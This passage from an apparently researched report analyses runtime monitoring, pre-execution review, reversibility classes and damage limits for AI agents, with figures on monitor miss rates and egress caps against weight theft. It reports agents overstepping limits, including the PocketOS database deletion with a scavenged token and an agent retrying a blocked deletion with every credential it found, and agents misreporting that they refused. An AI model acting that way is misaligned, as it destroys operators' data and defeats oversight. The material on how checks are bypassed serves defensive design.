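Sokolov and colleagues also object to measuring false alarms by the mean time until one occurs. A long mean doesn't cap the chance of a false alarm in a given period. For example, a detector could stay silent for the first million actions and then raise an alarm with probability one half at every action. Its mean time to a false alarm would be just over a million actions, but at 10,000 actions a day it would detect nothing for the first 100 days and be unusable afterwards. They prefer to cap the chance of a false alarm within any window of m actions, given that none has occurred before. If this chance is at most α, the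 mean time to a false alarm is at least 1 + m(1/α − 1). A cap of 1% per day of 10,000 actions therefore guarantees a mean of at least 990,001 actions.

For a deadline of m actions, Egea-Roca and colleagues propose a test that adds up the evidence from the last m observations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. They prove that the chance of missing the deadline is at most

F₁( F₀⁻¹( (1 − α)^(1/m_α) ) ),

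where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of the sum under nominal behaviour and misbehaviour, and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm in an interval of m_α observations. The inner part of the formula finds the threshold that nominal behaviour rarely exceeds, and F₁ gives the chance that misbehaviour stays below it. The table applies the formula to the suspicion scores, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. This permits about one false alarm per million actions, as before.

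| Deadline (actions) | Chance of an alarm in time, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 7 | 70% |
| 10 | 94% |

A monitor with this much evidence per action is therefore quite good if the company can tolerate ten bad actions, but nearly useless if the company can tolerate only one.

The deadline also has to leave time for a response, so Nagaraj and Lee require the detection delay plus the reaction time to be shorter than the time the harm takes to become serious. In their example, a program checks a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, takes about 3.5 seconds to detect that its position is growing too fast, and takes another 0.05 seconds to act. The position would reach its limit after 20 seconds, so there is enough time. If the program checked only every 30 seconds, its average delay would exceed 17 minutes, and no change to the threshold could realistically make up for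 that.

If an operator needs ten minutes to answer an alarm, the coding agent takes about 70 more actions before the operator responds. With a CUSUM delay of 7 actions, the total is about 77, which leaves plenty of time if the harm becomes serious after 500 bad actions. If one bad action is enough, an alarm that only notifies the operator comes too late to prevent serious harm.

### A deadline of one action

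*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives the best test for a deadline of any length. An alarm counts equally at any point within the deadline and not at all afterwards. The test maximises the chance of an alarm within the deadline, averaged over all the moments when misbehaviour might begin, given that no false alarm has stopped the monitor earlier.

Write L_t for the likelihood ratio of the observation at action t. With a deadline of two actions, their test uses the quantity

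L_t + L_(t−1) × L_t.

The first term is the evidence that misbehaviour began with the current action, and the second is the evidence that it began with the previous one. Longer deadlines add a term for each earlier starting point within the deadline. The alarm threshold also varies with recent observations, because waiting for more evidence is sometimes worthwhile.

When the deadline is one action, only L_t remains, and the best test is the Shewhart test, which judges each observation separately against a fixed threshold. Tajer and Heydari credit this result to earlier work by George Moustakides. It also holds for the worst starting moment and the worst history. If observations are independent, those from before the first bad action reflect only nominal behaviour, so accumulating them does not help determine whether the current action is bad.

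In the example, a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations. The first bad command has an average score of 2, so it triggers the alarm only if it scores at least 2.75 standard deviations above that average, which happens about 0.3% of the time. If CUSUM's total is zero, the first bad command triggers it with a probability of only roughly one in six million.

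Tajer and Heydari also show that a simpler test with a constant threshold becomes optimal even in the worst case as false alarms get rarer, provided the deadline grows beyond the scale of ln γ/D. In the example, this scale is 7 actions, the same as Lorden's formula gives. A monitor that relies on accumulating evidence is of little use when the deadline is much shorter than this scale.

The same limit applies when the monitor checks a command instead of a score. The probability that a test of a single action catches misbehaviour is at most its false-alarm rate times the largest likelihood ratio. Suppose the fatal deletion looks exactly like the routine removal of a test volume, which makes up one in 1,000 of a well-behaved agent's actions. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1,000, so a monitor with one false alarm per million actions catches the deletion at most 0.1% of the time. To be sure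 of catching it, the company has to accept an alarm on every such removal, or about ten a day.

If well-behaved agents issue the command only once in a million actions, the monitor can flag it every time within the same false-alarm budget. But an alarm on the first bad action counts as a success in the optimality result, even if the command has already run.

A company can also gather more evidence from the same action by checking it with several monitors. Nagaraj and Lee show how much this depends on the monitors making different errors. If N monitors have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two, the variance of their average is

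σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

Ten monitors with independent errors would catch the first bad command 94% of the time, the same rate as one monitor checking ten commands. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors would catch it only 2% of the time, and even an unlimited number would catch it less than 3% of the time. Monitors that run on the same AI model or read the same log may well have errors this strongly correlated.

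The deadline may be longer than one action if the agent shows signs of misbehaviour earlier. Before the deletion at PocketOS, the coding agent had picked up an access token from an unrelated file. A monitor that flagged this as misbehaviour would have had at least one more action, perhaps several, in which to respond. Early signs help most against an agent whose plan requires visible preparation, but an agent that mistakes the production database for a test one may do nothing unusual before the destructive command.

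### Stopping after too many harmful events

A monitor can also count harmful events directly and shut the agent down when there are too many. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper mainly about certification before deployment, Singh (2026) proves a limit on what an agent can do under such a monitor. The limit holds for any strategy, even if the attacker can see the monitor's rule and current total.

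The monitor starts from a reference rate p₀, a rate of harmful events that the defender accepts. After each task, it compares how well p₀ explains the record with how well a range of higher rates explains it. It averages the likelihood ratios over H such rates, where H is the planned number of tasks, and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/α. An agent whose rate never exceeds p₀ has a chance of at most α of being stopped. For H of at least 8, the number of harmful events above the reference rate is at most

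√( ½ × H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)) ) + 1.

The square root appears because the evidence grows with the square of the excess. If the excess after t tasks is E, the record contains at least about 2E²/t nats of evidence against p₀. The monitor stops the agent once this evidence reaches ln(1/α) + ln H. The first term comes from the false-alarm limit, and the second from trying H alternative rates.

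Suppose a harmful event is a clumsy edit, and p₀ and α are both 1%. Over a day of 10,000 edits, the company accepts 100 bad ones and the monitor permits at most about 440 more. Over 100 days, the company accepts 10,000 bad edits and the monitor permits at most about 4,650 more, so the excess falls from 4.4% of all edits to under 0.5%. The learning guarantees that grow with √T behave the same way.

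Singh shows that if a monitor compares p₀ with only one higher rate, an attacker can choose a steady rate between the two, and the excess can then grow in proportion to the horizon. For 100 tasks in two simulated robot settings, the worst possible excess was about 14 events when the monitor used the full range of alternative rates, and 35 or 24 when it used a single alternative.

In live tests, agents attempted 24 simulated tasks per run while an attacker watched the monitor's total. Monitoring reduced the average number of violations per run from 12.00 to 3.81. It stopped 45 of the 48 runs under attack and none of the 48 control runs. Singh notes that part of the reduction in violations came from agents completing fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

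An average of 3.81 violations is reassuring only if the company can tolerate each one. Singh states that the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible events before an alarm, and the formula is a poor fit for rare catastrophes. If p₀ is one in a million, H is 10,000 and α is 1%, it permits an excess of about 35,000 events, more than the number of actions in the day. The monitor itself does better, but near the end of a day without incidents, it would still let two database deletions pass and stop the agent only after the third, because the long clean record counts against the higher rates. It can't protect a company that can't tolerate one deletion, because it responds only after deletions happen.

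### The claim that no runtime policy can help

Nagaraj and Lee go much further. In their model, an irreversible event such as the loss of a production database arrives at random at a constant rate λ, and its probability over a period T is

1 − e^(−λT).

They claim that this probability is the same under every runtime policy, regardless of the number of monitors, how often they check, their thresholds and what they are allowed to do after an alarm. It can be lowered only before deployment, by making the action impossible for the agent. If λ is one in a million per action, the coding agent has a 1% chance of destroying the database each day and a 97% chance over a year.

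The proof takes only a few lines. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the event has no duration and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the controller does while the agent runs. The number of events is then independent of the controller, and so is the chance of at least one. The argument is valid, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge by calling it a corollary. Their simulation draws the time of the catastrophe independently of the controller, so it illustrates the result but doesn't test it.

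An earlier chapter makes the same point about the financial losses from a single run of an agent. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of runs, and the company wants the average loss in the worst 1% of runs to stay below $2,500. Catastrophes alone bring that average to nearly $30,000. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no amount of review or rollback can meet the limit. This follows from their axiom that neither affects catastrophic losses, which means review can never intercept the irreversible action.

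### When the assumptions hold

Whether review can intercept the action depends on how the company connects the agent to its tools. An agent's command passes through software before it takes effect, and that software can hold it for approval, so a deletion command can be reviewed before it destroys anything. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitors observe attempted actions before those actions reach a gate that may block them, and the review lever delays an action until a person confirms it.

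They acknowledge that if some time passes between the start of an action and the point where it becomes irrevocable, the assumption fails and the controller can partly influence the risk. But they classify a confirmation step or a settlement delay as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. Their result is therefore narrower than the phrase "every runtime policy" suggests. It rules out reacting to a finished action, but not review before execution, which holds an action until a person or program has approved it.

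The assumption about timing is also doubtful, because a controller can change the probability of catastrophe by switching the agent off. If the company stops it after 5,000 actions, the day's risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. With a constant λ this is a poor trade-off, since alarms can't be used to predict when the catastrophe will come and the company loses half a day's work to halve the risk.

Alarms become valuable if the danger rises when the agent misbehaves. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database normally and a one-in-1,000 chance during misbehaviour. If the agent takes 5,000 actions after it starts misbehaving, it has a more than 99% chance of destroying the database. An automatic stop after 7 actions reduces this to 0.7%, and waiting another 70 actions for an operator to stop it reduces it to 7.4%. Nagaraj and Lee say that their result still holds when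 the chance of destruction per action varies, as long as the controller can't influence whether the agent is misbehaving. However, their list of runtime interventions includes revoking a permission, which changes the available actions and therefore, by their own assumption, changes that chance.

Both assumptions hold when the monitor reads a log of commands that have already run, the harm is complete by then, and nothing unusual comes before it. A mistaken deletion in the middle of routine work can easily meet all these conditions. In that case, Nagaraj and Lee are right that more monitors and better thresholds would be wasted effort. The conditions fail if every dangerous command has to wait at a gate, or if misbehaviour usually shows itself early enough for an automatic stop. A defender who relies on a gate has to check that it covers every route to the action. The impossibility result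 still applies to any command that can bypass the gate, such as a direct call with a token that the agent found in a file.

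## Reviewing irreversible actions before they run

Holding an action until someone approves it avoids the main weakness of an alarm, which may sound only after the damage is done. But the coding agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If a person spent three minutes on each, review would take 500 hours a day, so the company has to choose which actions to hold.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them. They count an action as exactly restorable only if it meets three requirements:

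1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deletion at PocketOS failed the second requirement, because only Railway could restore the data.

The table lists the five classes, each with the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest and one tool from their tests. Several of the tools belong to Git, a program that keeps a history of a project's files. A commit is a saved version in that history.

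| Class | Chance of recovery | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Showing which changes will go into the next commit |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Making a commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
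| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's approval | Running a command that changes data in a database |

Creating a table is in R2 because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind. Clearing the list of chosen changes is in R3 because someone may have chosen only some of the changes in a file, and choosing that file again includes all of them. In the R4 example, the database makes the change final before the tool reports back, so a later command to cancel it has no effect.

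The classifier assigns each action the class of its worst effect, and it assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A rule can lower the class when the command matches a narrow, harmless form, but such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something.

The classes don't measure how bad an effect is, and even a routine email to a customer is in R4. The company should therefore hold for review the actions in R3 and R4 that could also seriously harm it. For the coding agent, these are the 100 dangerous actions.

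### Disclosure and combinations of steps

A backup can't undo a disclosure, because the harm is that somebody else now has the company's data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Under their rules, an operator can't lower that class.

Actions that are reversible on their own can be irreversible together. If the agent deletes only a backup, the company can make a new one from the live database, and if it deletes only the live database, the company can restore it from the backup. If it deletes both, the data is gone. The second deletion is the irreversible one, so whether a deletion is reversible depends on what the agent has already done.

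Disclosure can happen in the same way. Reading customer records and fetching a web page both change nothing, but a web request can also carry data out. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a session guard for this case. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises an action to R4 if it could send data out, unless all its destinations are on an approved list.

Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In the file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where there were any. Merging the versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's change, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. An action that the company can safely undo at first may therefore be much harder to undo a few hours later.

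### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 115 of the tools (21.5%) in R4 and 333 in R0. These figures count each tool once, although agents use some tools far more than others. Apparently irreversible actions made up a far smaller share of Anthropic's sample of tool calls.

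The labels are drafts written with the help of AI, and the only check on them so far is weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, but for 139 of those he approved, in batches, ratings proposed by an AI. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The disagreements are concentrated among the 31 tools that the draft labels call restorable. He left only one in that class and moved the other 30 up. These disagreements matter most because the software doesn't ask for approval in R0 and R1, so if he is right, it would let many tools run that it should hold. Waghmare and Sufi attribute some of the differences to unclear rules, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure.

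Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public benchmarks and counted how often each policy would have required approval. Some runs contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 of the 47 they could trace the success to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
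|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard beats the simple read/write rule in the second row only because it treats web requests as a possible way for data to get out. When web requests were treated as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. The sample is also small, so a policy that really missed nearly 10% of attack actions would still hold all 29 about one time in 20.

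The number of requests is a bigger worry for the company. The guard asked for approval on about 22% of the agent's calls in the harmless runs. At that rate, the coding agent would produce about 2,200 requests a day instead of 100, which would take nearly 110 hours to review. A coding agent's rate may well be lower, because the benchmarks include many customer-service tasks such as changing bookings. The company would still need to narrow the list by severity.

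### When agents stop by themselves

Nobody would need to hold actions for review if agents reliably stopped before dangerous ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask.

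A model scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks where they shouldn't. The best pair score in the category for high-stakes actions was 53.3%.

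The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such a change, compared with 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that nothing happened.

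The figures somewhat overstate the danger. In another 17.8% of those runs, the agent did no harm but was counted as failing because it didn't say that it had stopped. An AI pipeline wrote the tasks, although human annotators judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues submitted the study in May 2026, so newer models may do better. But the researchers found that models better at completing tasks aren't reliably better at holding back.

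Telling the agent to be careful is unreliable. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared such an instruction with a separate check that runs before each tool call. With the instruction, GPT-4o completed 4.2% of the tasks that the user had explicitly authorised, down from 79.2% without it. With the separate check, the seven models tested blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, leaving roughly one in ten unblocked, and completed between 75% and 92% of authorised tasks. The completion range is rough because there were only 24 authorised tasks.

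### Five hours of review a day

If the company holds only the 100 dangerous actions and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the reviews take five hours a day, every day of the week.

The agent may also have to wait for review. If it did nothing while waiting, it would lose five of its 24 hours and about 2,100 of its actions. An action held at night might not be reviewed until morning. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel.

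The usual reply is to let a program make most of the decisions. Anthropic does this in the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code, where a second AI model approves or blocks actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. These customers chose auto mode, so they may differ from other customers in ways that explain part of the increase. Delaying the most dangerous actions often does little harm anyway. Deleting a production database can nearly always wait until morning, and the agent can do other work in the meantime.

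Approval fatigue is a more serious objection, because it makes the five hours of review less valuable. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval request partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's reviewer would reach the 50th request halfway through the day's work.

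Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A reviewer who sees only dangerous actions and is responsible for the database would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

Reviewer fatigue can be reduced by asking for approval less often and making each request worth reading. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans the agent submits, although some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that company policy, not the agent, should determine which actions need approval, and that each request should name the exact action and what it will change. For example, a reviewer has more reason to stop at a request to delete "the volume that holds the production database and its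 backups" than at a request to run a command on a volume with a long identifier.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also recommend requiring approval just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, chosen for their detail, and found that only six made clear where such checkpoints were. A customer may therefore have to ask a vendor which actions its system holds for approval.

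### False alarms and misses in a deployed check

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published its error rates. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower stage, which reasons before it answers, rechecks what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

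| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false alarms and add misses, but it can't catch anything the filter missed. At these rates, the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions would produce about 850 false alarms with the filter alone and 40 with both stages. If a person spent three minutes on each, the daily work would take more than 42 hours with the filter alone and two hours with both stages.

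The second stage is clearly worth having for most of the agent's actions, but it may not be for the 100 dangerous ones. Suppose the agent attempts to delete the $5 million database once a year. The expected loss is $850,000 a year with both stages and $330,000 with the filter alone. In the worst case for false alarms, the filter flags all 100 dangerous actions every day, and reviewing them takes five hours. If a reviewer earns $50 an hour, that costs about $91,000 a year, far less than the $520,000 saved by dropping the second stage. This assumes that the reviewer judges the flagged actions correctly, which the experiment with the testers gives reason to doubt.

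In the experiment, tired reviewers also added little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%.

All these rates depend heavily on the test. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate on artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an 81% miss rate across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous.

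Ambiguous permission also explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The check usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

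### One attempt or twenty

A miss rate applies to a single attempt, so the chance of harm also depends on what happens after the check blocks one. Suppose the check misses 5% of attempts to delete the database. If the first block ends the agent's access, the deletion succeeds only if the check misses the first attempt, and the chance of harm is 5%. If the agent keeps its access and tries 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

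1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Blocked agents sometimes try again. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate blocked one coding agent's attempt at a destructive operation seven times as the agent tried every credential it had found. Such persistence was rare, since the gate blocked any request in only 5 of 90 steps.

Auto mode returns control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The table shows the chance that a harmful action gets through before each limit applies, if the agent keeps attempting it.

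| Miss rate | Access ends at first block | Three blocks in a row | 20 blocks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 17% | 17% | 43% | 98% |

These figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. If the check always returns the same result for the same command, 20 identical attempts are no more dangerous than one. But an agent usually changes its approach after a refusal, and auto mode gives it the reason for the block so that it can find a safer way to work. The true risk probably lies between the one-attempt and 20-attempt figures, although it could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal. To keep the chance of harm at 5% over 20 independent attempts, the check could miss only about one attempt in 390.

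If access ended at the first block, false alarms from the two stages of auto mode together would cut off the coding agent about 40 times a day. Anthropic gives false alarms as its reason for letting the agent continue after a block. A company could compromise by ending access only when the check blocks one of the 100 dangerous actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the agent would then lose access by mistake about once every two and a half days.

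Even then, the 5% figure holds only while the agent stays locked out. If the deletion was an honest mistake, the company will probably correct the instructions and restore access. An agent that makes such a mistake once a year will make 20 attempts in 20 years, which again gives a 64% chance of losing the database.

### Commands that look alike

A check can also fail because it misjudges what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so a check that reads only the command can't tell what will be lost. In one project the command removes only files that the software can generate again, but in another it removes the source code and its history.

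Caper is a system that judges an agent's commands by their effects instead of their text. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads, and which outside addresses it tries to contact. An AI model then compares this record with what the user asked for. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

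On 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool, and paired each with a matching task whose tool is harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the other systems, while Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Judging actions by their effects can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas adjusting a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

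A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy. It can't take back a message that has left the machine, so Caper switches off outside connections and reports attempts to make them. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database through a call to an outside provider, Railway. In a trial run, Caper would have recorded the attempt to contact Railway, but it couldn't have shown that the call would delete the database. For such calls, the company has to judge the request without seeing its effects, or limit what the agent's credentials allow.

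## Limiting what one action can do

Review before execution makes a fatal command less likely to run, but a command that gets through still does all its damage at once. The company can also limit what a single command can do. If a deleted database stays recoverable for two days, or if the agent can remove only a few records at a time, one bad action does little damage and the operator has time to respond. Harm then builds up gradually, so limits on accumulated damage become useful again.

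### Actuator limits

Control engineers have a precedent for this. An actuator is a device that carries out a controller's commands, such as a valve or an engine, and every actuator has a physical maximum. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, add a lower, artificial maximum, chosen so that no sequence of commands can bring the plant into a dangerous state. Their plant follows the same kind of equation as that of Bai and colleagues, without the noise, and its commands must satisfy

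(u_k)_i² ≤ γ_i for every command i,

where u_k contains the commands at step k and γ_i limits the size of command i. Like Murguia and colleagues, they enclose the reachable states in an ellipsoid, then search for the largest limits that keep the ellipsoid out of the dangerous region. Limits of zero would also be safe, but the controller could then do nothing.

In the reactor with one temperature sensor, for example, any deviation from the set point shrinks by 10% per step. If no command can shift the temperature by more than u degrees per step, the deviation can never exceed u/(1 − 0.9) = 10u, ignoring noise. If the vessel fails at 20 °C above the set point, a limit just below 2 °C per step makes failure impossible, however long the attacker tries.

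This guarantee doesn't depend on a monitor, so it also covers an attacker who makes no effort to hide. Murguia and colleagues redesign controllers and monitors to shrink the set of states a stealthy attacker can reach while keeping a required level of performance in normal operation. Their result doesn't cover an attacker who is willing to set off the alarm.

Kafash and colleagues test their method on a simulated convoy of three vehicles driving one metre apart at 60 km/h. Each vehicle has a basic cruise control and a second controller that receives data by radio. The attacker takes over the second controller. With the original limits of about 1 metre per second squared on that controller's commands, the attack made two vehicles crash. Tightening the limits to about 0.2 ensured that no attack through that controller could cause a crash, but the vehicles took longer to reach the desired speed.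 This guarantee assumes that the basic cruise control keeps working.

Avoiding more dangerous regions reduces performance further. In a smaller example with two commands, keeping the plant out of one dangerous region lowered the maximum commands by 3% and 28%. Keeping it out of a second region as well lowered them by 53% and 72% from their original values.

If the plant is unstable, no limit of this kind bounds the states an attacker can reach, because a small deviation grows by itself. Kafash and colleagues note that there may also be no bound when deviations neither grow nor shrink. The company's data fits this second case, since lost records don't come back on their own. If each action can delete ten records, the loss after n actions can reach 10n records. A limit per action therefore only slows the loss, and someone still has to stop the agent.

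*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) combines actuator limits with attack detection for a plant. The attacker must stay within the limits and keep the probability of detection below a chosen value up to a given step. This is close to the company's situation, where the limit on each action only has to contain the damage until an alarm stops the agent.

### Delayed deletion

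Railway made a change of this kind within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the 48-hour recovery window now also covers deletions made through the API.

Abdelwahab adds in a Railway blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers can undo the deletion themselves. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. The agent's call had set off a chain of deletions that made PocketOS's backups look unavailable to the customer.

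The coding agent takes 20,000 actions in 48 hours, so an operator who needs the time of 70 actions to answer an alarm has plenty left. Such a delay works best if the data goes offline at once while the provider keeps a copy. A missing database is hard to overlook, but if it kept working until the end of the window, people might not notice the deletion until it was permanent. The window also has to be longer than the company's slowest response. A deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening, which is too soon for a company that doesn't check its alarms at weekends.

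Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again. That seems right for this call, provided the agent's credentials don't let it end the 48-hour window early. But a command that erases every record in a database leaves the volume in place, so the window doesn't apply. The window doesn't prevent an outage either, although an hour's outage costs the company far less than losing a $5 million database.

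### Snapshots and separate backups

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits an agent into a process that reasons but can't run anything and an engine, a separate process that runs commands but doesn't reason. Just before the engine deletes or overwrites a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database, it saves a copy of the current state, called a snapshot. The reasoning process has no access to the engine, so an agent that has gone wrong can't tamper with the snapshots.

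Fokou reports that the design blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false alarms. This result measures only the check that runs before each action, so it doesn't show that restoring from a snapshot works. He also acknowledges that effects on outside systems, such as sent emails and calls to other companies' services, may not be reversible. The PocketOS deletion was one such call. He recommends human approval for irreversible effects.

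A backup is separate if the credentials that can delete the original can't delete the backup. Railway keeps such backups at another site in case of a hardware failure or a disaster, whether or not the customer has set up any. The newer a separate backup is, the more it limits the harm. If the company makes one every six hours and a day's changes are worth $10,000, a deletion loses at most $2,500 of data, plus the cost of the outage.

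Backups expire, which sets another deadline. If an agent corrupts records gradually and the company keeps each backup for 30 days, someone has to notice within 30 days of the first corruption, because after that every remaining backup contains corrupted records.

### Narrow permissions

The access token the agent found at PocketOS was valid for the whole account. Railway also offers tokens that cover only one workspace, project or environment. With a token for the staging environment alone, the agent shouldn't have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. He promises to revisit this but doesn't announce a finished change.

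Removing a permission is like setting one actuator's limit to zero. A zero limit would cripple the convoy's second controller, but a coding agent can do nearly all its work without permission to delete production volumes.

Fokou suggests narrowing permissions further by giving the agent only the tools it needs for its current task, so that an attacker who hijacks it can misuse only those. But in his design the agent chooses which groups of tools to load, so the design probably protects much less against an untrustworthy agent unless something else controls the loading.

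Railway's own connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab makes the stronger claim that an agent can't go rogue there because the set of tools is fixed. But the agent could still misuse any of those tools.

### Copying a model in eleven days

A single command can start the theft of an AI model's weights, but the weights are a very large file, so a cap on outgoing data makes the theft slow. Sending a one-terabyte file at one megabyte per second takes about 11.6 days. If an alarm cuts the connection within an hour, the thief has at most 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.4% of the file.

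*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also notes that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Theft is serious because a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model without restrictions, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Anthropic introduced such caps, called egress bandwidth controls, in 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes them as preliminary. The company expects that the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before detection, even for an attacker who has otherwise deeply compromised its systems. It gives no figure for the rate. It reports that one benefit of the work was being forced to understand how data leaves its systems.

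In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls the caps experimental and says it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Anyone who needs access to the weights must also get a second person's authorisation. The security standard behind these measures doesn't cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders. The exclusion of insiders matters here because a capable AI agent with legitimate access to a company's systems resembles one.

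The figure of 0.4% depends on several assumptions:

- The cap has to cover every way out. With ten such connections, the whole file could leave in 28 hours, and an hour's loss would be 3.6%.
- The terabyte has to be the smallest useful version of the model. If a version a quarter of that size works nearly as well, a thief needs only 2.9 days.
- A partial copy has to be useless. This is plausible for 0.4% of a model's weights but false for customer records.
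- The alarm has to lead to a cut-off. If it sounds on Friday evening and nobody responds for 60 hours, nearly 22% of the file is gone.

A thief could also combine pieces of the model copied at different times. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, suggests regularly reordering the model's neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged but makes the pieces harder to combine.

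### Slower leaks

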